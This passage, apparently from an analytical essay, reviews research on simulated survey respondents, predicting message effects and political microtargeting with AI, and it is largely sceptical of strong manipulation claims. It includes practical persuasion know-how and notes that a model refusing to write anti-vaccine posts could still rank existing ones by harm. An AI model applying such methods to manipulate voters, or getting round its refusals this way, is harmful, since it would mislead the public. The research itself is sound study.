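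So a campaign can't correct a simulated poll by stretching or shrinking all the group differences by a standard amount. It would have to survey real people to learn whether its own set-up exaggerates or understates them. Kennedy and colleagues found that the models did much worse for rare groups such as Black Republicans, although hard-to-reach groups are often given as the main reason to simulate anyone. In an earlier Verasight test, summarised in the company's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, simulated answers to familiar political questions came within four points of the public's. But the errors averaged 10 points for subgroups and reached 30 for the smallest.

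### How closely a twin resembles its original

The best-known results for digital twins look much better than Pew's. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and built a twin of each person from the transcript. The participants answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and gave the same answers about 81% of the time when asked again two weeks later. The twins matched the participants' answers about 69% of the time, or 85% as often as the participants matched themselves. Twins built from basic demographic facts instead of interviews scored 71% on this relative measure, so the interviews helped.

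A later dataset, Twin-2K-500, gave similar results. It contains over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, and twins built from it had an accuracy of 72%, or 88% relative to the people's own consistency. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports these figures, but found much weaker results in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represent was only about 0.2, which accounts for 4% of the differences between people. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports that a study that came out in September 2026 reached a similar conclusion, that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they represent.

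A simulation can score 88% on relative accuracy and 0.2 on correlation. Suppose 80 of 100 townspeople favour the tram, and 90 of the 100 give the same answer when asked again. A program that says "yes" for everybody matches 80 of them. Its relative accuracy is 80/90, or 89%, slightly better than either published figure, yet it contains no information about who opposes the tram. It scores well because accuracy gives credit for knowing the common answer. Correlation measures whether a twin's answers differ from other twins' answers where the real people differ.

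The real twins are better than this program, as the effect of Park's interviews shows. But the high percentages are weak evidence that anyone can build an accurate copy of a citizen and consult it in private. This limitation hardly matters for estimating a town's average, but it matters a good deal for tailoring arguments to one person, which would require knowing how she differs from her neighbours.

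### What simulated respondents are good for

Simulated people are much cheaper to poll than real ones. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to an article reproduced in QOSHE's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026). A thousand short answers from a language model usually cost a few dollars and arrive within minutes. At that price, a rough answer is good enough for some purposes.

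The most careful test of the method comes from Baltimore. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, 2026) built a simulated twin of each of 1,271 people who had taken a local survey in 2025, using their profiles and answers to 258 questions. The twins ran on GPT-4.1, by then an old model, and answered 22 questions that were new in the 2026 survey. The researchers publicly registered the predictions before anyone asked residents the questions, so the model could not have seen the answers.

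The twins were good at predicting how the questions would rank by average answer. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual one, compared with only about 0.2 for two simple statistical forecasts from the 2025 data. The twins were even better at predicting which questions would divide city residents from county residents, with a correlation of 0.88. They failed to predict which questions would divide conservatives from liberals, but there was little to predict because those two groups hardly differed on local matters such as shops and travel.

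Some of the individual predictions were quite inaccurate. The twins predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past 24 hours, but only 37.5% had. They also predicted that people walked a few times a week, when the average answer was closer to a few times a month. As in the earlier studies, the twins' answers varied too little. These errors are tolerable when choosing questions for a survey, because the survey itself will correct them, but not when a newspaper publishes the predictions as results.

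A campaign could likewise try fifty slogans on simulated voters and pay for a human survey of only the best five, although ranking slogans by how much people say they like them is easier than predicting how the slogans will change opinion. Simulated answers can also supplement a small human sample. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) used a large Korean survey of media use to compare simulated answers with partial pooling. Partial pooling takes a small human sample and pulls the figure for each small group towards the overall average, so that a few unusual people don't distort it. It gave better estimates than the simulated answers did by themselves, but not better than a statistical model of the human data that used the simulated answers as an extra input.

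### Recalling a poll and forecasting a change

The results are more consistent when grouped by the model's task. On well-known questions, simulated polls can do nearly as well as human ones. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one system of digital twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 on the vote for Congress. On newer or more obscure questions, it was off by up to 12.8 points. Pollsters ask about presidential approval every week, so a model with access to those results can come close without simulating individual respondents.

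Simulating more people barely improves accuracy. Going from 500 to 5,000 real respondents cuts a poll's random error by about two thirds. When Morris and colleagues made the same change with simulated respondents, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Most of the error came from mistakes that all 5,000 answers shared because the same model produced them. Using newer models or giving the model current news did not reliably help either.

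The Baltimore study suggests that models can predict answers to new questions up to a point, though this is harder than with familiar ones. The answers were new, but the attitudes behind them, such as what city residents think of their local shops, had probably changed little for years. Forecasting a change in opinion is harder still. Suppose 40% of the town supported the tram in March, and in May the council admits that it will cost twice as much. A model given the March poll can repeat the 40%, but to forecast support in June it has to predict how people will react to the news, how much they will hear of it and what their friends will say. Verasight's Senate forecasts came closest to testing this, and they were least accurate for the voters whose choice depended least on habit.

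Simulated polls in their present form are therefore less useful for steering a population than their low price suggests. Governments and large campaigns can already afford to ask real people the familiar questions. They would gain most from reliable answers about small groups, new issues and sudden changes, where the simulations are weakest. But these weaknesses are little guide to how well the surveillance system Amodei describes would work. If the nurse had written to her sister about the tram, that system could read her opinion instead of simulating it.

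## Predicting what a message will do

The second premise, that AI can predict who will respond to which message, requires more than knowing people's current opinions. A government that read everyone's messages would know who opposes the tram line, but it still would not know which leaflet would change their minds.

### Four different predictions

A model of the public might predict any of four things:

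- Present opinion: what share of the town supports the tram today.
- Future opinion: what share will support it in June.
- The average effect of a message: how much higher support will be in June if everyone gets a certain leaflet than if nobody does.
- Individual effects: whose answer the leaflet will change, and in which direction.

Success at one does not guarantee success at the next. Today's opinion is a good guide to June's only if little happens in between. A correct forecast for June doesn't show how much the leaflet contributed, because support might have risen anyway. An average effect can also hide opposite reactions. Suppose the leaflet raises support by 17 points among young renters, who are 30% of the town's adults, and lowers it by three points among homeowners, who are the other 70%. The average effect is 0.3 × 17 minus 0.7 × 3, or a gain of three points. A campaign that knows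 only this average would send the leaflet to everyone and gain three points. If it knew how each group responds, it could send the leaflet only to the renters and gain 5.1 points.

Campaigns already use one kind of simulation for several of these tasks. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, Republican strategists poll Aaru's simulated voters on candidates and also use them to predict how real voters may respond to advertisements. Three invented sets of figures show why a good record at polling doesn't justify the second use:

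| | Support without leaflet | Support with leaflet | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real town | 40% | 43% | 3 points |
| Simulation A | 50% | 53% | 3 points |
| Simulation B | 41% | 42% | 1 point |

Simulation A would match any poll poorly, but it correctly predicts the leaflet's effect. Although Simulation B is within a percentage point of the true figure both times, it misses two thirds of that effect.

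Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether language models that simulate people's answers realistically also predict treatment effects accurately. They had three models simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment that tested 11 ways of changing people's views and behaviour on climate change. The simulated answers differed from the real ones by about 25 points on a 100-point scale, only slightly worse than the 23 or so points for two standard regressions fitted to human data. But the models' estimates of the average effects were off by about nine points, compared with little more than four for the regressions. Across countries, the realism of the answers had a correlation of only 0.10 with the accuracy of the predicted effects. Showing the models examples of similar people's answers made the simulated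 answers more realistic but the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

The models predicted what people did less accurately than what they thought. Belief in climate change had a correlation of 0.11 with taking action among the real participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75 in the simulations, so the models overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. Li and Ji used small, cheap models that were much less capable than the best of 2026, so better ones may make smaller errors. A company selling simulated voters would still have to show that its product predicts the effects of messages, which it cannot do by matching past polls.

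People whose votes are easy to predict are often hard to persuade. If a loyal Democrat has a 97% chance of voting for her party's candidate, a message in his favour can add at most three points. A message could add far more for a young man who has never voted and whom a model puts at 50%, but he belongs to the groups for which Verasight's simulated polls had their largest errors. He may be undecided, or he may have made up his mind years ago in a way that the model's data doesn't show. He is likely to be easy to persuade only if he is undecided, and even then he has to turn out.

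### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People can read a forecast and react to it. If the local paper predicts an easy win for the tram, some supporters may stay home (an underdog effect), and some undecided voters may join the winning side (a bandwagon effect). Either would make the forecast wrong, which raises the question of whether a published election forecast can be right except by luck.

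In *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954), the social scientist Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can be correct even if it changes how people vote. If P is the published forecast and f(P) is the vote that follows, the forecast is correct when f(P) = P. Simon showed that at least one such forecast exists if f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The result cannot be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%, so it must equal the forecast at some value from 0% to 100%.

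Suppose 52% of the town would vote for the tram if no forecast were published, and each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% lowers that share by 0.2 points because some supporters stay home. A forecast of 52% then produces a result of 51.6%, while a forecast of 51.67% produces a result that matches it.

The proof establishes that such a forecast exists, but not what it is. To find it, the pollster would have to know f, which describes the average effect of a message, in this case the forecast itself. Simon's argument also assumes that voters react only to the published number, but they might react instead to a rival's forecast or to a suspicion that the pollster has adjusted the figure. And the result may jump after all, for instance if a forecast below 50% makes the tram's main backer give up.

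A strong bandwagon effect could let a pollster steer a vote, because more than one forecast could come true. If a forecast of 45% would produce 45% and a forecast of 55% would produce 55%, the pollster could decide the referendum by choosing which one to publish, and the forecast would be accurate either way. This would require people to follow forecasts very closely, and the pollster to have a good idea of how closely.

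Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt extended the idea to machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using it changes the outcomes it is about. They measure how wrong a model is, on average, once people have reacted to it:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

θ stands for the model's settings, z for one person's data and outcome, and ℓ for the model's error on that person. E is the average over the population D(θ), which depends on the model in use, whereas ordinary machine learning treats the population as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it is the best one for the population that its own use produces, so retraining on new data changes nothing. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people react weakly enough to changes in the model and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions.

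A stable model can be a poor guide to action. Suppose a campaign's model predicts that young renters won't vote, so nobody knocks on their doors, and they don't vote. Retraining confirms the prediction every year, and the campaign never learns that a visit would have led many of them to vote. To find out, it has to visit some of them despite the prediction. A model may therefore have a very accurate record because it captures how people behave, or because its users have been making its predictions come true.

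This could happen without anyone intending to manipulate the public. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, worries in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) about leaders who ask an AI what the public thinks and reflect the answer back to it. If a party drops the tram because simulated voters dislike it, real voters hear fewer arguments for it and may come to dislike it too.

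### Predicting average effects

Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer ran the most extensive test of whether language models can predict a message's effect. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with almost 120,000 participants and 469 measured effects. They gave GPT-4 either the treatment group's text or the control group's and had it answer in the role of many different people. The predicted effect was the difference between its average answers for the two groups.

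In a 2024 draft paper, the effects GPT-4 predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not simply remembering results. Combined forecasts from many members of the public were about as accurate as GPT-4's. In his commentary on the final paper in *Nature*, Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, notes that combining human and model forecasts worked better than using either alone.

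He also points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. A correlation does not measure that kind of error. Li and Ji's results suggest that the exaggeration varies a good deal with the type of outcome and the wording of the prompt. If so, a campaign can't simply halve the predictions and needs real experiments to find out how much to correct them.

The 70 experiments covered different subjects, and some had large effects while others had almost none, which makes them easier to rank than twenty leaflets about the same tram. A high correlation across them therefore doesn't show that a model can choose among the leaflets. Ashokkumar and colleagues' second archive is closer to the campaign's problem because it contains 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many ways of influencing the same outcome. The model's correlations were lower there, though similar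 to those of combined expert forecasts.

Other tests agree that models often get the direction right:

- Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science*, study, compared GPT-4 with 119 experts on one large experiment about emotions and gender. The forecasts had correlations of 0.89 and 0.87 with the results, while the older GPT-3.5 managed 0.07.
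- Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, turned to experiments in real-world settings and reached an accuracy of about 78% on 276 of them, with weaker results on complex social issues.
- Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated three experiments on foreign-policy decisions. GPT-4o matched the human results in all three when people decided alone, and got the direction right in five of six comparisons when they decided in groups. The human experiments came out in 2022, so the model may have read about them.

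Training on past experiments also helps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. They report that on completely new studies, their best model's predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers. This is a gain in realism, which in Li and Ji's data was a poor guide to how accurately models predicted effects.

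People are poor at predicting which political messages will persuade, so they are a weak baseline for AI systems. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. Staff of campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations did no better than laypeople, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that neither group did much better than chance.

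This seems hard to reconcile with the accurate human forecasts in Ashokkumar's study. Those forecasts were probably more accurate in part because she and her colleagues averaged many people's guesses, which cancels out individual errors. Broockman's messages were also rival arguments about the same issues, so their effects differed less than those in a mixed collection of experiments would. A campaign would learn more from a current model's score on those 172 messages than from another correlation across unrelated studies.

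Even a modest ability to rank messages can be dangerous. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone choose the most harmful ones from an existing set.

### Testing messages on real people

Campaigns that distrust both consultants and simulations can run experiments. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed all 146 experiments that the company Swayable had run on videos about candidates for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in the 2018 and 2020 elections. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and over 500,000 respondents. Respondents watched either a campaign's video or an unrelated one, such as a video on texting while driving,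 and then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

The average advertisement in the 2020 presidential race moved this measure by 0.8 points, and the true effects of different advertisements had a standard deviation of about 0.3. Both figures were higher in other races. Overall, the standard deviation was about half the average effect, so advertisements 50% more effective than average were common.

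Rules of thumb would not have identified the effective advertisements. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether advertisements worked better if they were negative, made people angry, cited facts, or had other features that scholars and consultants recommend. Features that predicted success in one election usually failed to in another. The closest they came to a consistent result was that "pushy" advertisements made viewers like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, but these advertisements had no reliable effect on vote choice.

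Testing can therefore pay for itself. Suppose, using Hewitt and colleagues' cost assumptions, that a Senate campaign has $1 million, an advertisement costs $15,000 to make, and airing the average one wins a vote for every $200. With a single untested advertisement, the campaign wins about 4,900 votes. Making five instead and showing them to 20,000 survey respondents at $2.50 each leaves $875,000 for airtime. If the test picked out the best of the five without error, that one would be about 59% better than average and would win some 7,000 votes. Real tests are noisy and capture only part of this gain. In simulations that account for this noise, the best strategy was to spend 10% to 13% of the media budget on experiments. Hewitt and colleagues, who ran the simulations, assume that the differences between advertisements shrink in proportion when people see them on television instead of in a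 survey.

In this example, a perfect simulation of voters would save the campaign the $50,000 it paid respondents and let it screen far more than five advertisements, but the gain from choosing well is limited. If a presidential campaign had a hundred advertisements that varied as much as those of 2020, and knew for certain which was best, that one would move viewers by 1.5 to 2 points. Perfect prediction would therefore about double the average effect, which is valuable in a close race but far too little to support the strong version of the claim. A much larger effect would require a kind of message that these campaigns did not have.

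### Predicting who will change

Individual effects are harder to predict, partly because nobody can observe them. A model therefore cannot learn them directly, and nobody can check a prediction about a single voter. Researchers can only compare average effects between groups of voters, which takes many more people than measuring one overall effect. The tram trial needed about 4,000 people in each trial group to detect an effect of three points. It would need about 16,000 in each to detect that the effect is three points larger for one half of the town than for the other.

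Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, tested how well digital twins reproduce the way people change their minds. In the original study, people read a statement about a political issue and rated how much they believed it from 0 to 4. They then saw other participants' views and could change their rating. The researchers built twins of 341 participants from demographics and a short personality test, and showed each twin the views its human counterpart had seen. They ran the twins on 12 openly available models.

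The twins' first ratings had a correlation of 0.31 at best with those of the people they imitated. The twins generally changed their ratings more than the people did, and their changes matched the people's only weakly. They also conformed too much. Proma and colleagues measured the correlation between the change in a rating and the gap between the first rating and the average one shown. It was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, and averaged 0.47 for the models that answer without reasoning first. Larger models were not consistently better.

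Richer profiles or the best commercial models might do better, and reacting to other people's ratings isn't the same as reacting to a campaign's argument. Still, if the residents of a simulated town copy each other too readily, they will produce bandwagons that the real town would not. A forecaster who took Simon's f from such a simulation would also overestimate how far voters follow the crowd.

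Earlier models had similar trouble with effects that depend on circumstances. When Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, the model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, according to *The AI interviewer*. In an interaction, the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a leaflet works on renters but not on homeowners.

People also find it difficult to predict a message's effects. In *Politicizing mask-wearing* (2022), 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect Republicans and Democrats. They overestimated the effects, especially on Democrats, whom the messages hardly moved.

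For some messages, there may be little difference between groups to predict. *Endorsements vs. information* reports that facts about COVID vaccines raised the intention to get one by similar amounts across the range from strong Democrats to strong Republicans. If most factual messages work like that, a campaign gains little by choosing recipients by party. Endorsements by politicians can divide people, but not always as expected. In October 2020, Donald Trump's endorsement made Republicans more willing to get vaccinated and Democrats less willing. By April 2021, endorsements by Barack Obama and Joe Biden made unvaccinated people in both parties less willing, which surprised the researchers.

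### Learning by trial and error

A persuader might try testing messages instead of predicting their effects. An online shop can improve a headline without a theory of its customers by showing two versions to random visitors and keeping the one that sells more. A language model can write a thousand versions of an argument overnight, so a persuader could try them all and keep whichever worked best. Kokotajlo's imagined system, which refines its tactics over millions of conversations, works roughly like this.

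Using feedback to improve messages requires measuring the right outcome, which is hard for political opinions. A shop can record every sale, but a campaign can't see how each person voted because ballots are secret, and the election result comes too late to adjust the messages. Campaigns can measure clicks within seconds, but people also click on things that annoy them. A chatbot can ask its user what she thinks, but she may agree out of politeness, and it would have to ask again weeks later to learn whether any change in her opinion had lasted.

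The system must also assign messages partly at random. If it sends its best argument to people who already seem sympathetic to the tram, it will overestimate the argument's effect by including support they already had.

By the same calculation as in the tram trial, telling apart two messages whose effects differ by half a point takes about 144,000 people per message, which would cost $360,000 per message at Swayable's price. Asking people's opinions beforehand reduces the number considerably, but few campaigns could test a thousand messages this way. Trial and error on a single person is also limited, because hearing a bad argument for the tram changes her slightly before she hears the next one.

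Simulations can make the trials cheaper without replacing them. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* proposes using model predictions as an extra measurement in experiments with real participants. Suppose a simulation of the whole town predicts that a leaflet will add six points, and a small human trial shows that the simulation overstates such effects by three. The corrected estimate is three points, and it is more precise than an estimate from the trial alone if the simulation's errors are consistent enough. Zhu and colleagues found that adding simulated answers sometimes but not always improved estimates from human samples.

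The companies that run popular chatbots and feeds are much better placed than any campaign to learn by trial and error. They can randomly vary what millions of users see, at almost no cost, and observe what the same people ask and write for months afterwards. They would still have to infer votes from conversations, but they could detect half-point differences. The option of trial and error therefore supports Amodei's worry about his own industry more than his worry about governments, unless a government runs such a service or can compel a company to cooperate.

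## Tailoring messages to individuals

A campaign that has some idea of who responds to what can microtarget, which means using data about a person or small group to choose or write a message for them. Cambridge Analytica claimed to do this, and Amodei and Kokotajlo both expect AI to do it far better.

To measure what tailoring adds, researchers have to compare the tailored message with the best single message a campaign could send to everyone. Comparing it with no message measures the tailored message's total effect, most of which a generic leaflet might also have produced.

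### How much there is to gain

Suppose the tram campaign has one leaflet about cheap fares and another about quieter streets. The table shows how many points of support each adds.

| | Younger half of town | Older half | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the fares leaflet | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Everyone gets the streets leaflet | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Each half gets the leaflet that suits it | 3 | 3 | 3 |

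Tailoring gains three points over sending nothing, but only one point over sending everyone the same leaflet. If the effects were 2.2 and 1.8 points instead of 3 and 1, a single leaflet would still gain two points, while tailoring would gain 2.2. However much the campaign knows about people, the benefit of tailoring depends on how differently they respond. If the fares leaflet worked better on both halves, tailoring would gain nothing over sending that leaflet to everyone.

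With τₘ(x) as the effect of message m on people with characteristics x, the gain from tailoring is

E[maxₘ τₘ(x)] − maxₘ E[τₘ(x)]

The first term is the average effect across the population when each kind of person gets the message that works best on them. The second is the average effect when everyone gets the same message, chosen to make that average as large as possible.

The formula assumes that the campaign knows x. If its data put a quarter of the town in the wrong half, tailoring would gain 2.5 points instead of three, losing half of its advantage. Personality is much harder to get right than age. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel's predictions from Facebook likes had, at best, a correlation of about 0.4 with measured personality. If the two halves were introverts and extraverts, predictions that accurate would put only about 63% of people in the right half, and the advantage would shrink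 from one point to about a quarter of a point.

### Advertisements matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence for targeting by personality. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by likes that tend to go with a trait, such as "Stargate" for introverts and "Making People Laugh" for extraverts. They ran three advertising campaigns for consumer products.

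The first campaign, for a British beauty retailer, reached 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. The researchers showed advertisements designed for introverts and for extraverts to both kinds of audience. Matched advertisements led to about 15 purchases per 100,000 people, 54% more than mismatched ones, which led to about 10. The two did not differ in clicks.

That 54% is the advantage over showing people the wrong advertisement. The published figures imply that matching was only 11% better than showing everyone the best single advertisement. The introvert advertisement brought 15.9 purchases per 100,000 introverts and 11.4 per 100,000 extraverts, so it would have averaged 13.6 across two audiences of equal size, compared with 15.1 for matching.

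In the second campaign, for a crossword app, matching appears to have added nothing by this standard. The researchers matched advertisements to people's openness to experience, which is how far they prefer novelty to convention. Matched advertisements led to 31% more installations than mismatched ones. But the advertisement designed for conventional people did slightly better than the other one even among people who prefer novelty. Showing it to everyone would have led to about 7.5 installations per 1,000 people, compared with 7.2 from matching.

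The third campaign promoted a puzzle game to a mostly introverted audience. A message about winding down after a hard day led to 15% more installations than the company's usual message, which promised "intense action". Because the campaign had only one audience, it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from matching the message to introverts and how much from better writing.

In a 2018 letter, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson raised the separate objection that the original researchers had not randomly assigned people to the advertisements. The researchers picked the audiences, but Facebook's software determined who within each audience saw which advertisement, and it favors people likely to respond to the one being shown. The people who saw a matched advertisement may therefore have already been more likely to buy. The original researchers replied that Facebook's software was highly unlikely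 to explain their results. Their findings hold after adjusting for age and, in the second campaign, gender, but Facebook can sort people by many other characteristics. Delivery was at least uneven in the crossword campaign, where Facebook showed the matched advertisement to 18,210 conventional people and the mismatched one to only 8,926.

Later researchers could not avoid the problem by using the platforms' own A/B tests, which compare advertisements. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) points out that platforms direct different advertisements to different users in these tests too, so researchers cannot separate the effect of an advertisement from the choice of who sees it.

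### Choosing among tested advertisements

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues randomly assigned political advertisements to participants in survey experiments that they ran in 2022 and published in 2023. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes the design. In the first phase, over 23,000 participants either watched one of many videos or, in the control group, read basic information about a policy. The policies were an immigration bill and a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. A machine learning model then used the results to match videos to people. In the second phase, over 5,000 participants saw the best video from the first phase, a random one, or the one the model picked for them, while a control group again saw no video.

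In the study, targeted messages were about 70% more persuasive than the best single message, a larger advantage than the 50% in the first tram example. But the advantage varied a good deal between the two policies. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in a summary of the study, reports that targeted messages on immigration were over twice as persuasive as the best single one. On basic income, the choice of video mattered less. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that even randomly chosen videos moved opinion on basic income, while only targeting clearly moved opinion on the immigration bill. Targeting on immigration therefore probably doubled an effect that was small to begin with.

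The model did just as well with one fact about a person, such as party, as with up to four. This counts against the idea that a persuader with enough personal data could work out what would persuade each person. But the experiment may have been too small to show a benefit from the extra facts. Sorting 23,000 participants by party, age, ideology and moral values, and then dividing them among many videos, leaves very few people in each group to learn from.

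Tappin and colleagues also tested targeting for a campaign that aims to move people in one political direction and can choose a different issue for each person. Targeting was no more effective than showing everyone the same well-tested video, although it was clearly more effective than showing untested videos. Hewitt and colleagues' work on campaign advertisements suggests that this may be because testing alone already provides much of the gain from using a good message instead of an average one.

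More data about people has improved tailoring in at least one case. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* estimated how different messages would affect the energy efficiency of the light bulbs people choose. Compared with the best uniform message, matching messages to people by ten characteristics improved average efficiency by 0.01 on the study's scale, and matching by twenty improved it by 0.04. Each 0.01 can cut energy use by over 0.5%. People's reasons for buying a light bulb may vary more than their reasons for supporting legislation, or may be easier to predict from a survey.

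### Messages written by a language model

Tappin's model could only pick from existing videos, but a language model can write a new message for each person. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this on 8,587 Americans. Participants first gave ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote 200-word arguments, each on one of four issues. One group received arguments tailored to them using between one and nine of these facts, a second received untailored arguments, a third received arguments tailored to somebody with different characteristics, and a control group received no argument.

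The table shows how many points each kind of message added to support for the position it argued for, compared with the control group.

| Issue | Tailored to the wrong characteristics | Tailored correctly | Not tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 4.2 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 1.0 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.2 |

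On average, the untailored messages did slightly better than the tailored ones. The difference could be chance, and the results don't rule out a real advantage for tailoring of just under one point. Each extra fact about the participant added 0.13 points, which could also be chance. No one had tested the untailored messages to find the best, so a campaign that did might have had one that was even harder for tailoring to beat.

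Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may work well on nearly everyone, or that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes. The second explanation fits the results of simulated polls, in which models often exaggerate how much a person's views follow from their profile. Of the two, only the reliance on stereotypes is a problem that better models could overcome. GPT-4 was the best public model when they ran the experiment in July 2023, but it is far behind the models of late 2026.

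*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion and warned of a "manipulation machine". In the first two studies, 440 and then 804 British participants rated how persuasive they found ten real political advertisements from Facebook, from 1 to 5. Software had scored each advertisement by how much it should appeal to people who are open to experience. Ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points for each standard deviation of mismatch between the advertisement and the person. In two more studies, with about 800 participants each, language models rewrote advertisements to suit people high or low in openness. The effect was 0.03 points with ChatGPT. With the older GPT-3, it was about 0.01 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

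The two papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Simchon and colleagues compared messages that matched the reader with messages that didn't. The same comparison would have given Hackenburg and Margetts an impressive result on NATO, where correctly tailored messages were almost six times as effective as incorrectly tailored ones. But they also tested untailored messages, and the correctly tailored ones were a third less effective than those.

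The studies also measured different outcomes. Someone can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their mind. Simchon and colleagues defend their use of persuasiveness ratings with a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and attitudes or intentions, but that means the ratings account for only about 17% of the variation. Hackenburg and Margetts' participants were more likely to say that a tailored message would appeal to people somewhat like themselves, even though tailored messages did not change their views more than untailored ones.

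The most alarming figure in Simchon and colleagues' paper is that better matching would persuade an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people. They got this figure by simulating how many ratings would rise above the middle of the scale if a typical mismatch became a perfect match. The simulation didn't measure changes in votes, and it compared a perfect match with a typical mismatch rather than with a good general message.

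*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that pop-up warnings did not remove the benefit of matching. If the benefit is real but small, transparency rules may therefore do little to reduce it. The benefit may be smaller on other topics. The LSE Impact Blog (2025) reports that very finely targeted messages about climate policy were not "a uniquely powerful persuasion weapon", although different groups prefer different climate policies.

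### Personalised debate

Targeting might work better in a conversation, where the persuader can use what it knows about the other person to answer objections. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person, and gave some debaters personal data about their opponents. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main result as GPT-4 with personal data having 81.2% higher odds of persuading its opponent than a human without such data, or a 64.4% success rate.

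The 64.4% success rate is the 81.2% increase in odds expressed as a probability, not the share of people whose minds GPT-4 changed. If two debaters are equally persuasive, the odds between them are 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% makes them 1.812 to 1, which is a probability of 1.812/2.812, or 64.4%.

The comparison also replaces the human with GPT-4 at the same time as it adds personal data. Measuring the value of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* made this kind of comparison with both written messages and conversations. Most versions moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither tailoring nor dialogue was clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. Personalisation also had only a small effect in a much larger 2025 study of chatbots by Hackenburg and colleagues.

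Dalmiere and colleagues' own experiment is a further reason for doubt. Their 835 participants read texts on ten questions, chosen because people in Salvi's debates had changed their minds most about them. All the texts written by language models were personalised, so the experiment cannot show what personalisation adds. But GPT-4's personalised texts moved opinion no more than neutral ones did. Either GPT-4 succeeded in Salvi's debates because of the debate format, or its success depended on other details that the later experiment did not reproduce.

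A chatbot can tailor its arguments to a voter without having a profile of her. If she says she opposes a planned tram line because of the construction noise, the chatbot can address that concern. What she says may be more useful than her age or party, which would make personal data less valuable for a conversation than for a leaflet.

### Does it matter how long the AI has known someone?

A profile of ten facts gives an AI system much less information about a user than the long-term interaction that Amodei and Barnes have in mind. Two experiments from 2026 come closer to such interaction.

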